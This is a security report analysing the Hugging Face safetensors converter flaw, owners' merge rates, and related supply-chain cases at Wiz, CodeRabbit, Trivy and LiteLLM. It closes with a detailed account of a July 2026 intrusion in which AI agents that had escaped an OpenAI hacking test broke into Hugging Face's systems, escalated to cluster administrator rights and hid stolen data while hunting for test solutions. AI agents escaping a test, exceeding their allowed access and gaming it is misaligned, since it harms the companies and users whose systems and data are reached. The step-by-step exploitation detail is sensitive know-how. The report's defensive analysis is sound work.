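### What the company has not said

Hugging Face has not said whether it replaced SFconvertbot's token. A replacement would leave no public trace, because a Space's token is stored in its settings, not its repository. HiddenLayer said it had not taken the token, but someone else might have found the same flaw and taken it. Replacing the token would have required little effort and would have shut out anyone who held a copy.

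HiddenLayer also asked openly whether someone had already compromised the service. Hugging Face was in the best position to find out. If it kept records of the token's use, it could have looked for uses from outside the converter. It also had every file the bot had ever proposed, so it could have repeated the conversions on a clean machine and compared the results. The company does not appear to have published findings from any such search, or to have advised owners who had merged the bot's files to check them. HiddenLayer did recommend that owners investigate every repository under their control.

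The service continued after the report, and Hugging Face's pages show the Space running in mid-2024 and again in early 2026. HiddenLayer had counted 42,657 contributions from the bot by February 2024, and a later copy of the bot's Hugging Face profile page shows an unlabeled 51,307 beside its name. If both numbers count the same thing, the bot's total grew by about a fifth after the report.

### HiddenLayer's figures

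HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024), a press release from the day of the report, describes the 42,657 contributions as pull requests. That description is probably close to correct, since Casey and colleagues later collected a similar number of them. The figure counts changes the bot proposed, whether or not the owners accepted them.

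HiddenLayer also wrote that Google and Microsoft hosted 905 models between them and had accepted changes from the bot in some of their repositories. It does not say how many of the 905 had merged one of the bot's pull requests. The press release's wording, that companies with 905 models "relied" on the bot, could be misread as meaning that all 905 models had accepted a change.

Among the ten most downloaded models from each of the two companies, those that had merged a change from the bot had 16,342,855 downloads in the previous month. Google's image model, with 3.8 million downloads, probably accounts for almost a quarter of that total. The number of people affected would be lower, because automated systems often download the same model many times.

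Those downloads were at risk only if someone had already taken over the converter when the owners merged its files. A later attacker would have had to propose a new file and get the owner to accept it too. The press release leaves out this condition and says that the vulnerability affects everyone on the platform whose models have been converted. The download figure is better evidence of trust in the bot than of risk, because it shows that large companies had accepted the bot's weights into heavily used models.

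### How often owners merged

HiddenLayer looked at a few very popular models, whereas Casey and colleagues tried to collect every pull request the conversion tool had opened. They combined the public log of early conversions with a list of SFconvertbot's activity on the hub. After they removed duplicates, pages they could not retrieve and bot activity in Hugging Face's own repositories that was unrelated to conversions, 43,596 pull requests remained. The paper gives the same number for the bot's activity before this filtering, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake. The tool had converted models in 35,094 repositories.

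Owners had merged 13.9% of the pull requests (about 6,060), left 83.5% open (about 36,400), and closed the remaining 2.6% without merging.

The merge rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Since the overall rate is so close to the 2023 rate, most of the pull requests must date from 2023, and probably less than a tenth are from 2024. This agrees with HiddenLayer's count, which had already passed 42,000 by February 2024. The bot therefore opened most of its pull requests before the report came out, while the converter still loaded pickle files without restrictions.

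A merge rate counts every model equally, even though some models are downloaded far more than others. The hub held 996,939 model repositories when Casey and colleagues queried it in August 2024, so about 6,000 merges affected well under 1% of them. But a few of those merges were in some of the most downloaded models on the site. An attacker could have reached many people if only one or two owners of such models had accepted a forged file.

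The researchers also checked whether owners deleted their old pickle file after merging the converted one. In their sample of older repositories, 394 of those that had used the tool (98.7%) still had the PyTorch file. People can therefore still load the unsafe file by mistake, but anyone investigating a forgery can also compare the original weights with the converted ones. A difference would not prove tampering, because, as Casey and colleagues warn, an owner may update one file and forget the other.

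### Whether owners distrusted the bot

Casey and colleagues suggest that owners left so many pull requests open because they did not trust the tool or did not want to use it. The reason matters for security because an owner who distrusts the bot will probably inspect or reject a forged file, while one who never looks at the pull request will leave it open for others to load.

Part of the evidence is a comparison with Hugging Face's own employees. Pull requests made by staff had a merge rate of 93%, while 84.3% of other developers' pull requests stayed open. If these two groups make up the whole set, the overall figure of 83.5% open means that staff made only about 1% of the pull requests. Staff also had an advantage because they often worked on repositories that they or their colleagues could change, whereas a stranger's abandoned model had nobody ready to merge a pull request. For example,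 Narsil's GPT-2 Large conversion was in a repository whose organisation already included a safetensors contributor.

The researchers also read the discussions under the pull requests. Only 27 pull requests, fewer than one in a thousand, had comments from at least two people. There, owners wanted to verify that the converted file worked, and some reported corrupted files, crashes or worse results. These owners did doubt the tool, but their concern was faulty conversion. They are also a small group, limited to people who cared enough to comment.

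One developer questioned the point of safetensors. Hugging Face's developers replied that an attacker could steal write credentials from someone at a company and alter the weights that everyone else downloads, so Hugging Face's staff understood why altered weights were dangerous. Another commenter thought the format's real attraction was faster loading in a popular image-generation program.

Neglect explains the figures better than distrust. The bot's standard message to owners includes the line "feel free to ignore this PR", and many of them had never asked for a conversion. Owners who distrusted the file could have closed the pull request with a click, but they closed only 2.6% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests in 2023 also suggests that someone was requesting conversions in bulk, probably including many models whose owners were no longer working on them. A larger share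 of requests from people who wanted the result would explain the higher merge rate in 2024. Owners also had less reason to merge because users could already load the new file without their help.

### Why owners could not check the weights by eye

An owner who opens one of these pull requests sees almost nothing of the model. The page for Narsil's conversion shows four added lines, although GPT-2 Large has more than 700 million weights. The hub stores large files outside Git and leaves a few lines of text in their place, which include the file's size and its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, but the owner has no correct hash to compare it with, because a pickle and a safetensors file arrange the same numbers differently and so have different hashes.

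Showing the weights themselves would not help much. Each weight is a number such as 0.0213, which a person cannot judge on its own, and an attacker can spread a backdoor across many small changes.

Owners can also run the converted model and check its output, as the cautious ones in the study wanted to do. This would catch a corrupted file but probably miss a backdoor, because an attacker trains a backdoored model to behave normally until it receives a particular input, and the owner does not know which input to try.

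The converter's ordinary bugs also made tampering harder to detect, because an owner whose model got slightly worse after conversion had good reason to suspect a bug. Some faulty files even reached the main version of a repository. Hugging Face's *Updating SafeTensors*, a proposed fix to one model, reports that the existing safetensors file lacked the weights of the layer that represents words as numbers. It is unclear from the proposal who made that file. A file with every layer present but slightly different weights would be much harder to notice than one missing a whole layer.

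### Weights from pull requests that nobody merged

Since around the end of 2023, automatic conversion in the transformers library has also drawn on open pull requests, which the repository owner has not accepted, so the merge rate does not limit how far a forged file could spread. According to Hugging Face's description of the change, it skipped gated repositories, where users need permission to download, at least at first.

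The library checks that an existing pull request has the exact title the converter gives its own, and that the proposed change sits directly on top of the newest commit in the main version. It then checks that SFconvertbot is the author. According to a comment in the code, this last check is meant to prevent security breaches.

The title offers no protection, because anyone can copy it. The check on the newest commit is meant to catch outdated conversions. If the owner changes anything in the repository, even the description, the library ignores the old pull request and asks for a new conversion. If an attacker had used a stolen token to add a second commit to one of the bot's old pull requests, the check would also have rejected it, because the library accepts only one commit on top of the main version. But the attacker could have passed the check by opening a new pull request with a single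 commit.

Beyond that, the library relies on the author's name. It does not compare the new weights with the old ones, so it would have accepted a forged file from the real SFconvertbot account. Hugging Face's developers had guarded against strangers imitating the bot, but HiddenLayer's attack gave access to the bot itself.

The check was weaker than the comment suggests, even against strangers. An early version of the code spelled the name "SFConvertBot", with capital letters that the real account does not have, so the comparison always failed. When the comparison fails, the library requests a conversion and searches the pull requests again, this time without checking the author. A later version corrects the spelling but leaves the second search unchanged. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a stranger could exploit this on the live hub.

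The users most exposed were those who had asked for the safe format. Hugging Face apparently also wanted to start conversions for users who had not asked. Its *Release v4.39.0*, which came out about a month after HiddenLayer's report, lists both a change called "Automatic safetensors conversion when lacking these files" and the reversal of that change. The release therefore did not include it, and it is unclear whether a later one restored it. The attempt suggests that the library's developers considered the converter safe to rely on within weeks of the report, or had not taken the report into account.

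A forged file could therefore have reached further than the merge rate suggests, but nobody has published figures that show how much further. Many of the 36,400 open pull requests would fail the library's test because their repositories have changed since. Those that still pass are mostly in repositories that nobody has updated, where owners are also least likely to notice a new pull request. The demonstration widgets on the models' pages also use unmerged conversions, so a forged file could have reached their users too.

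### How serious the danger was

The strongest reason for alarm is that malicious pickles were already on the hub. In the same month as HiddenLayer's report, the security company JFrog found about 100 models there with genuinely harmful code, according to Security Boulevard. About 95% of them were built with PyTorch. One opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives a remote attacker a command line on the victim's machine. If a cautious user had followed Hugging Face's advice and submitted such a file to the hosted converter, and the converter had accepted it, the attacker would have got a command line in the same environment as the bot's token, without having planned to attack the converter. There is no evidence that this happened.

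No one is known to have abused the converter, but this is only mildly reassuring because few people are known to have looked. HiddenLayer said it had not detected any compromise of Google's image model, but did not describe a search. Casey and colleagues studied whether owners merged the files, but did not compare the weights. A good backdoor would also be undetectable in normal use. An audit report had made the flaw public in May 2023, so an attacker could have exploited it before HiddenLayer explained it.

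The attack's own limits are better reasons for calm. Someone who forged a conversion could change how a model behaved, but could not use the safetensors file to run code on the computers of people who loaded it. They could have added other files to a pull request, but an owner would have spotted those more easily. To reach most of a popular model's users, they also needed its owner to merge the change.

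Attackers also had more direct routes. According to Security Boulevard, Lasso Security reported almost 1,700 insecure access tokens on Hugging Face and GitHub in December 2023. A thief could have used any token with write permission on the hub to replace a model without the owner's approval. The converter could thus realistically have been used for a quiet attack on one or two well-known models, but the mass compromise HiddenLayer described would have required thousands of owners to start merging files they had been ignoring.

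HiddenLayer had a commercial interest in the larger story. Its press release ends by promoting its AISec Platform, and its report recommends scanning models for malicious content before using them. That interest helps explain the choice of figures and the emphasis on scanning, but it gives no reason to doubt the demonstration, which relied on public source code and produced a visible pull request on the hub. A scanner could have caught some malicious pickles before the converter opened them, but Hugging Face already scanned uploads, and a scanner that looks for hidden code would not detect altered weights in a safetensors file. The report's other recommendation addresses the cause more directly. It advises against running arbitrary code in the same application that performs an important community service, even inside a sandbox.

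OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software security risks, included the case as a supply-chain risk in its 2025 top ten for applications built on language models. In its example, an attacker uses a format-conversion service, or one that merges several models into a new one, to put malware into a publicly available model. OWASP credits HiddenLayer with this attack, but HiddenLayer tampered only with its own model. OWASP had good reason to group the two kinds of service together, because both open files from strangers and publish results that other people trust.

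## 2024 to 2026: the same weakness in other automated services

The converter was dangerous because it read files from strangers, code in those files could run, and the environment where it ran held a credential that was valid far beyond the job. A service can safely meet one or two of these conditions. Spaces run strangers' code by design, and a bot that opens only its owner's files can hold a powerful token at little risk. When a service meets all three, anyone who can submit a file can act with the service's authority.

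Researchers found the same weakness as the converter's in another part of Hugging Face within weeks, and later in a popular code-review bot. In 2026 attackers exploited it in a security scanner, and the damage spread to a widely used AI library.

### Hugging Face's inference service

Hugging Face's Inference API lets visitors to a model's page try the model without installing anything. It runs models on the company's servers, including ones that users have just uploaded. In April 2024 the cloud security company Wiz published the results of its researchers uploading a malicious model.

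They copied the language model GPT-2, altered it to open a reverse shell when loaded, and uploaded it as a private model. When they requested a prediction from it, the service loaded the pickle, which gave them a command line on Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face's scanner did not stop this, because the service ran pickles even after the scanner had marked them as dangerous.

The researchers then made a version that was easier to use. They replaced some functions in the Python program that handled the model's output, much as HiddenLayer had replaced the converter's size check. The new version answered questions normally but ran a command when a message contained a secret keyword.

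The model ran in a container on a cluster, a group of machines that run many containers under shared management. On Amazon's cloud, a machine can request its own credential from an internal address, and the container could request the credential of the machine it ran on. The researchers exchanged this credential for a token that worked on the cluster. The exchange required the cluster's name, which they failed to guess. They found it in a label after using the machine's credential to look up the company's machines. With the token, they could list the containers in the cluster and read secrets stored there.

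Wiz says these secrets could have given access to other customers' models. A shorter summary in Wiz's threat database says the researchers did access other customers' models, Spaces and datasets. The full account describes reading secrets but not opening anyone else's model, so the more cautious claim is safer to rely on.

The researchers also examined Spaces, where the converter runs. A user can supply a Dockerfile, a set of instructions for building a container. The finished container ran code in a restrictive, isolated environment, which gives some support to Hugging Face's confidence in its containers. But code that ran during the build could reach an internal store of container images that many customers shared, and had permission to overwrite any of them. If the converter's image was in that store, an attacker could have replaced the whole converter without submitting a model. Wiz does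 not discuss this possibility or describe overwriting any images.

Wiz recommended blocking containers from requesting the machine's identity and requiring a login for the image store. In a post published alongside the research, Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues and more strictly separated the areas where models run from the rest of its systems. It had also become a Wiz customer. The company had considered banning pickle files but decided to keep supporting them, with scans and warnings, because so many people still used them. Its post acknowledges other recent security research on pickles but does not mention the converter.

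### CodeRabbit

The weakness does not depend on pickles, because many other kinds of file can make a program run code. CodeRabbit is an AI tool that reviews and comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to software, on GitHub. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) explains how researchers at Kudelski Security ran their own code on CodeRabbit's production server in January 2025.

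When CodeRabbit reviews a change, it runs standard code-checking programs on the changed files. One of them, RuboCop, checks Ruby code. RuboCop reads its settings from a file in the repository, and those settings can name an extra Ruby program for it to load and run. Anyone proposing a change could therefore supply both the settings and the program.

The researchers signed up for a free trial of CodeRabbit and gave it access to one of their private repositories. They then opened a pull request containing a settings file, a short malicious program and another Ruby file long enough to trigger the check. RuboCop ran the program, which sent the server's environment variables to the researchers. While the program was running on its server, CodeRabbit posted a review warning that the code posed a critical security risk.

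The environment variables included a database password, keys for several AI providers and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub App. An app on GitHub uses its private key to sign requests for access tokens, each valid for one customer's installation of the app. The tokens expire quickly, but someone with the key can keep requesting new ones. Customers had given CodeRabbit's app permission to read and write their code, so an attacker with the key could have copied their private repositories, changed their code or replaced the programs they offered for download.

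The figure of one million repositories comes from CodeRabbit's website and, as Amiet points out, probably includes repositories on other sites, where the GitHub key would not work. GitHub showed more than 80,000 installations, each covering one or more repositories, so an attacker would still have had a very large choice of targets.

The researchers tried the key on a couple of installations and used it to list CodeRabbit's own private repositories. They did not change anyone's code. They also looked at a few files on the server, but stopped there to avoid disrupting it.

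CodeRabbit had a sandbox for tools like RuboCop but had mistakenly deployed RuboCop outside it. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company disabled RuboCop within an hour of the warning, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within twelve. It then checked its other services, found none outside the sandbox, and added an automatic check to prevent a repeat. It found no evidence that anyone besides the researchers had used the flaw. The company published this account seven months later, on the same day the researchers published theirs.

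Qodo Merge Pro, a competitor of CodeRabbit, had the same problem. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes running code on its server through a comment on a pull request. The researchers also obtained a key with administrator rights over the company's Amazon cloud account. An attacker could also have gained write access to its customers' repositories. In the CodeRabbit article, Amiet says that some other vendors never answered Kudelski's warnings and that their products were still vulnerable.

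### Trivy

Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security, scans software for known vulnerabilities. Aqua develops it on GitHub and automates much of the work with GitHub Actions, which runs scripts called workflows in response to events in a repository, such as a new pull request.

One of Trivy's workflows used a trigger called pull_request_target, which the security company Snyk calls a known risk because the workflow runs with the project's permissions rather than those of the outsider's copy. On 27 February 2026 a stranger opened a pull request, and the workflow downloaded the stranger's code and ran it with Trivy's credentials (Plerion, 2026). *20 Days Later* (BoostSecurity, 2026) reports that BoostSecurity's scanner had detected the faulty workflow three months earlier.

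The stranger's code searched the machine's memory and sent out the access token of aqua-bot, a service account. At least 33 workflows across Aqua's open-source organisation used this token, which gave write access to several repositories. Plerion blames hackerbot-claw, an account run by an AI agent, for the theft, but BoostSecurity thinks another account probably stole the token and hackerbot-claw tested it a day later.

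Aqua disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days. During that time, an attacker with one token that still worked could have used it to steal the new credentials, according to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) confirms that the attacker kept access through credentials the company had missed.

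On 19 March the attacker used aqua-bot to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also tampered with trivy-action, a workflow step that other projects use to run the scanner. Projects usually choose a version of trivy-action by its tag, a label such as 0.34.0 that points to a commit. Anyone with write access can move a tag, and the attacker moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious commits. BoostSecurity counted more than 10,000 workflows on GitHub that refer to trivy-action.

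Projects that used these tags began running the malicious code without changing anything. It collected passwords, tokens and keys from the machine's memory and from more than 50 places on disk, then ran the real scan, so the output looked normal. The malicious version of Trivy was available for about three hours, and the altered tags for about twelve.

Three days later, the attacker used separately stolen credentials to publish two more malicious versions of Trivy on Docker Hub, a site for sharing container images. The same day, an attacker made internal Aqua repositories public. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Defaces Aqua Security’s Internal GitHub Org* (2026) reports 44 repositories, which the attacker renamed in under two minutes.

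OpenSourceMalware traces that attack to a second service account, Argon-DevOps-Mgt, which had rights in both Aqua's public organisation and its internal one. Seven hours before the attack, this account created a branch (a separate line of changes) in a public repository and deleted it within the same second. The account's branches normally started a workflow, but this one did not. This looks like someone checking whether a stolen token worked. The evidence is circumstantial, and Aqua Security confirms only that the repositories became public. If OpenSourceMalware is right, a single token was enough to reach the company's internal code from the open-source project.

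Aqua removed the malicious releases, restored or deleted the tags, and revoked tokens throughout its open-source organisation. It also began to replace long-lived tokens. The company found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial product, which it builds on separate systems that share no credentials with the open-source project.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs use language models from many companies through one interface. Its developers ran Trivy as an automatic security check whenever they built a new version. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how this check probably gave an attacker the means to publish as LiteLLM.

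The build did not specify a fixed version of the Trivy scanner, so it could use a malicious one. All build steps also shared one environment, which held permanent credentials for publishing new releases. Trivy did not need these credentials but could read them.

On 24 March an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main site from which Python users install libraries. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attacker appears to have bypassed the project's build system and uploaded them directly, so the malicious code was not in LiteLLM's public source code. The malicious versions searched users' machines for passwords, keys and tokens, which could give the attacker access to more projects. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes a similar attack on another library, telnyx, to the same exposure through Trivy.

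Estimates of the number of downloads differ. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, repeats a count of 46,996 in 46 minutes, and LiteLLM also says the files were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI later reported more than 119,000 downloads over two hours and 32 minutes. These counts imply broadly similar rates, about 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute, so the disagreement is mostly about how long the files were available. PyPI's figure is the better one to use because PyPI runs the site and published a timeline. Neither figure shows how many people lost credentials.

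PyPI estimated from the download rate that 40 to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it specified exact versions of its libraries.

LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and hired outside investigators. It released a clean version on 30 March from a new build system that runs security scans and publishing in separate environments. The project also moved to PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones.

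### How the cases compare with the converter

| Service | Files from strangers | How the code ran | Credential within reach | Known use of the credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors converter | Any public model | The service loaded a pickle | SFconvertbot's token, which could propose changes to other people's models | None |
| Hugging Face's inference service | Any uploaded model | The service loaded a pickle | The machine's identity, which led to secrets in a shared cluster | Researchers read secrets |
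| CodeRabbit | Pull requests, including from trial users | A settings file named a program to run | The GitHub App's private key, which could write to customers' repositories | Researchers listed repositories |
| Trivy's workflow | Pull requests from anyone | The workflow ran the submitted code | aqua-bot's token, which could write to several Aqua repositories | Attackers published malicious releases |
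| LiteLLM's build | None directly, but it downloaded a scanner that attackers had altered | The build ran the scanner | Permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM | Attackers published malicious releases |

LiteLLM fits the pattern least well, because its build did not accept files from the public. The attackers got in by altering a well-known security tool that its developers had chosen. The case still matters for the converter because it shows that trusted files can change without warning. A service that refuses public uploads can still run a stranger's code if it installs the latest version of its tools.

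The converter's credential also gave an attacker less power than those of CodeRabbit and Trivy. An attacker with aqua-bot's token could publish a release that people installed at once, whereas one with SFconvertbot's token, as far as anyone has shown, could only propose a new file. Power over the million repositories in the CodeRabbit case was therefore very different from power over "any repository" in HiddenLayer's summary, although the transformers library reduced the difference by loading some files that no owner had accepted.

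At Trivy, the malicious releases came three weeks after the malicious pull request. By March the attacker had working credentials and no longer needed the faulty workflow, so fixing the workflow alone could not have stopped the releases. Similarly, restricted loading in the converter blocks new malicious pickles, but it would not have stopped someone who had already copied SFconvertbot's token.

Researchers attacked the converter, the inference service and CodeRabbit, and stopped once they had demonstrated the weakness. The Trivy case shows that malicious attackers also look for such tokens and know how to use them. This makes an attack on a conversion service more plausible, but it is not evidence that one took place. The cases also cannot show how common the weakness is, because researchers rarely publish a report about a service they failed to break into.

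People discovered the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM within hours, partly because the malicious releases contained code that they could find and read. PyPI received 13 user reports about LiteLLM, the first 79 minutes after the upload. A forged model conversion would contain no such code, so it would probably have gone undetected for much longer.

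## July 2026: Hugging Face's dataset workers are broken into

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems through its dataset workers, the programs that open and process uploaded datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI models that had escaped an internal test of their hacking ability and were searching for the test's solutions. They got in much as HiddenLayer had in 2024, by uploading a file for one of the company's own services to read, but this service's credentials gave much wider access than a bot's token.

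Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a far more detailed timeline, and OpenAI published a technical report in August.

The timeline runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, shortly after Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents' network access. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, counts 17,613 recovered actions. According to daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them (44%) took place on Saturday 11 July, the day the agents got in. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems and the rest of the time preparing elsewhere. Hugging Face added this distinction to its timeline after publication.

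### What the workers did

The hub shows previews of many datasets so that people can look at a few rows without downloading everything. Programs called workers open the uploaded files to produce these previews. OpenAI identifies the compromised programs as "dataset server workers" and says the first stolen data came back through the web address that supplies a dataset's first rows.

The same part of the company also converts datasets to Parquet, a compact format for tables. Hugging Face's profile page *Parquet-converter (BOT)* describes the official account that pushes the converted files to dataset repositories. This bot is the closest dataset equivalent of SFconvertbot, but it adds its files on a separate branch without asking the owner.

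The agents' code probably ran in workers that did this conversion. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* and Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) both call the compromised program a conversion worker. A single pool of workers may well have handled both previews and conversions.

It is less clear which account the agents used to save what they stole. Hatagale describes a loop in which the worker processed a malicious dataset, the results went into a dataset the agents controlled, and the agents read them back through the hub. The bot could have written some of those results as part of an ordinary conversion, but no public evidence shows that the agents used its account. They did not need it because, according to OpenAI, on 10 July an agent had found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the hub.

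### Reading files on the worker's disk

The first weakness involved HDF5, a file format for large collections of numbers. An HDF5 file can contain a path to another file that holds its data. This lets people describe existing data without copying it, but it also means that whoever opens the HDF5 file may read another file on their own disk.

The agents published a dataset whose configuration listed three such files. One pointed to the place where Linux, the worker's operating system, lists a running program's environment variables. The other two pointed to the worker's source code. The worker read all three files, treated their contents as rows of data, and returned the rows to the agents.

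Delinea, which sells software for managing credentials, says the environment contained cloud keys and a permanent password for an internal database. The source code showed the agents how the service processed a dataset's configuration, which would have helped them look for a second weakness.

Hugging Face's datasets library had blocked an earlier attempt, in which the agents told the worker to fetch data from web addresses, including the internal address where a cloud machine gets its own credentials. The library checked these addresses against a list of permitted ones and rejected them. But reading a local file involves no web address, so the check did not apply.

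The disclosure of 16 July described both of the agents' ways in as code execution, and called the first a "remote-code dataset loader". The later timeline corrects this, as none of the agents' code ran during the first theft. The worker only had to follow a path, so a ban on running code from uploaded files would have left that route open.

### A template in place of a number

The second weakness did let the agents run code. It involved fsspec, a Python library that can assemble a dataset from pieces of other files. A description lists each piece and its starting position, which should be a number. The library also accepts a template in place of that number. A template is text with blanks that a program fills in by evaluating short expressions.

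A template can save its author from writing thousands of similar entries, but its expressions are dangerous because Jinja2, the tool that evaluates them, gives them access to Python objects. Unless the program restricts that access, an expression can start from a harmless object and reach a function that runs any Python code. The agents put such an expression in the position field, and the worker evaluated it.

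OpenAI says that one agent first established, without running a command, that the method would work. Soon afterwards, an agent used the method to run a command, the first known time that an agent executed its own commands on Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face's developers already knew about this kind of bug. Language models often come with a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the text format the model takes as input. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* notes that the company's transformers library evaluates these templates in a restricted environment. The dataset workers had no such restriction when they evaluated their own templates. The article also cautioned that this explanation of the break-in came only from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's report has since described the same flaw from the attacking side.

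The agents then used the template to install a small control program on the workers. The program fetched new commands from a public dataset on the hub every five seconds, ran them, and uploaded the output to the same dataset. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers this way. Limiting the workers to connections with Hugging Face would not have stopped this, since the commands and output all passed through the hub.

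### From one worker to the clusters

Kubernetes, the software that manages Hugging Face's clusters, gives each container a token for communicating with the cluster. By 10:10 UTC on 11 July the agents had read the token of a worker they controlled. From the same container they could also request the host machine's credentials, which had wider permissions.

The agents presented themselves as that machine and requested tokens belonging to the cluster's storage software. The cluster issued tokens valid for 24 hours. Hugging Face had given the storage software permission to start containers anywhere in the cluster, and had no rule to reject containers with full access to the machine they ran on. At 19:53 the agents started such a container and took control of its machine. They then spread across eleven machines, with copies that restarted each other, so deleting a few containers would not have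 removed them.

Six minutes later they logged in to the internal database with the password from the worker's environment. Between 20:23 and 21:32, they read a stored object that held 136 keys. Delinea quotes Hugging Face as saying that everything that followed, that day and the next, resulted from this.

Two of the 136 keys enabled most of what followed. One allowed new devices to join Hugging Face's private network, which ran on software from the company Tailscale. The agents started using this key at 21:23 and enrolled devices 181 times in all. Tailscale attributes the enrollments to a stolen key, not to a flaw in its software.

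The other credential belonged to a connector, an internal service through which staff and programs reach the clusters. Hugging Face had given the connector this one credential for all the clusters and had mistakenly placed it in a group with full administrator rights. At 22:43, less than thirteen hours after their first commands on a worker, the agents used the credential and became administrators of two clusters within one second. They also reached most of the other clusters that accepted it.

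OpenAI gives a narrower account of this step. It says the connector listed about 54 clusters. It describes administrator-level access to one, which the agents used to list its contents, and a privileged container in another. The accounts may differ because Hugging Face's covers the access the credential gave, while OpenAI's covers what the agents did with it. Hugging Face had the clusters' own logs, so its account is more reliable on how far the agents could have gone.

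The agents also found a signing key, which Hugging Face's systems used to prove that an identity token was genuine. With it, the agents could make new tokens whenever they wanted instead of relying on stolen ones. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* notes that a service can still reject a correctly signed token for other reasons, so the key did not necessarily give access to every service, but it did work on the ones the agents tried.

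### The pull request that shipped nothing

Access to the private network also helped the agents get around the protections on Hugging Face's own source code. They obtained a token from a GitHub App, an automated account of the kind CodeRabbit used. With it, they could change code and open pull requests in what Hugging Face called a small subset of its internal repositories.

On 13 July, according to OpenAI, the agents changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request. The repository's automatic tests ran code from the change, which sent a network signal to show that it was running. Hatagale says the agents were aiming to change a build script so that it would read the test machine's own token, much as the stranger's pull request had done at Trivy.

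The attempt went no further. Hugging Face's policy blocked malicious edits to build scripts when the machine was about to run them, even if the change came from an account with permission to make it. Nobody merged the pull request, and no release included the change. The company cut the agents' access later the same day, by 14:14 at the latest, which left them little time for another attempt.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls also denied 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys.

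The agents' goal is also part of the explanation. They were looking for answers to a test, and when they sent potentially destructive commands to the cloud provider, they asked for a dry run, which checks whether a command would be allowed without changing anything. An attacker who wanted to poison a popular library or delete data would have used the same access differently, and the build-script policy would have mattered much more.

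### What the agents read and copied

Hugging Face says the content the agents reached included five customer datasets. In its 16 July disclosure, the company had mentioned only "internal datasets" and said it was still checking whether the break-in affected customers. The timeline at first described the five datasets as holding solutions to security tests. It was edited on 30 July to say only that their names and files suggested a connection to such solutions.

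The breach extended beyond the five customer datasets. The agents read the internal database and records of people's searches in datasets. They took credentials for the private network, several cloud services, code repositories and the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories.

Delinea, relying on Hugging Face's timeline, said that the only observed use of tokens forged with the signing key was to read the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI later found that an agent had used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The file came from CyberGym, a set of security tests, so it may belong to one of the five datasets already counted.

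Some of the private material was also publicly accessible for a time. One agent moved a 16-megabyte private archive by encrypting it, splitting it into five parts and uploading them to a public dataset. Another agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, and others placed production secrets where separate agents could download and decrypt them. The encryption would have kept most people from reading the archive, but the report does not describe any encryption for the copied rows.

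### How far "no evidence of tampering" goes

On 16 July Hugging Face said that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean.

The company compared the hash of each package and container image with the expected hash. If the agents could not alter the list of expected hashes, this is good evidence that the files are unchanged, even if the record of the attack is incomplete.

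The finding about public models and datasets is weaker. The disclosure does not explain how the company checked them. The hub keeps a history of every repository, so investigators could have searched for changes made with the stolen credentials they knew about. But a change made with a user's valid token looks like the user's own work, and the agents held 14 such tokens before they broke in. The signing key makes tampering even harder to detect, because a forged token leaves no record of being issued. Hugging Face asked its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, which makes sense if only the owner would recognise some changes.

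The statement must also refer only to other people's content, because the agents wrote to public datasets to pass commands and hold stolen data.

The logs were hard to search because the agents had compressed and scrambled much of what they stole. A simple scan recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze, and the company found the rest after working out the scrambling key. Its investigators did this with GLM-5.2, an open-weight language model that they ran themselves, because commercial models had refused to handle the attack code. The agents had also run Tailscale's software with its reporting switched off.

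Hugging Face reviewed the internal database's audit log for the whole period and found that the compromised machines had written nothing to it. It also found no sign in its network records of anyone copying the data in bulk, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that this doesn't rule out smaller copies. Similarly, the finding that no unauthorised source code change shipped doesn't mean that every repository was left unchanged, since the pull request on 13 July did change one.

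The public models are still probably intact. Altering them would not have helped the agents find test solutions, and OpenAI's account, which draws on records from the attacking side, describes no changes to anyone's weights. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts overlap at several points where the companies could compare evidence. For example, OpenAI found credentials in the agents' files that Hugging Face had already identified as stolen and replaced. But neither report is an independent audit of Hugging Face's systems, and both companies had reasons to want the damage to be small.

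### Two years after the converter

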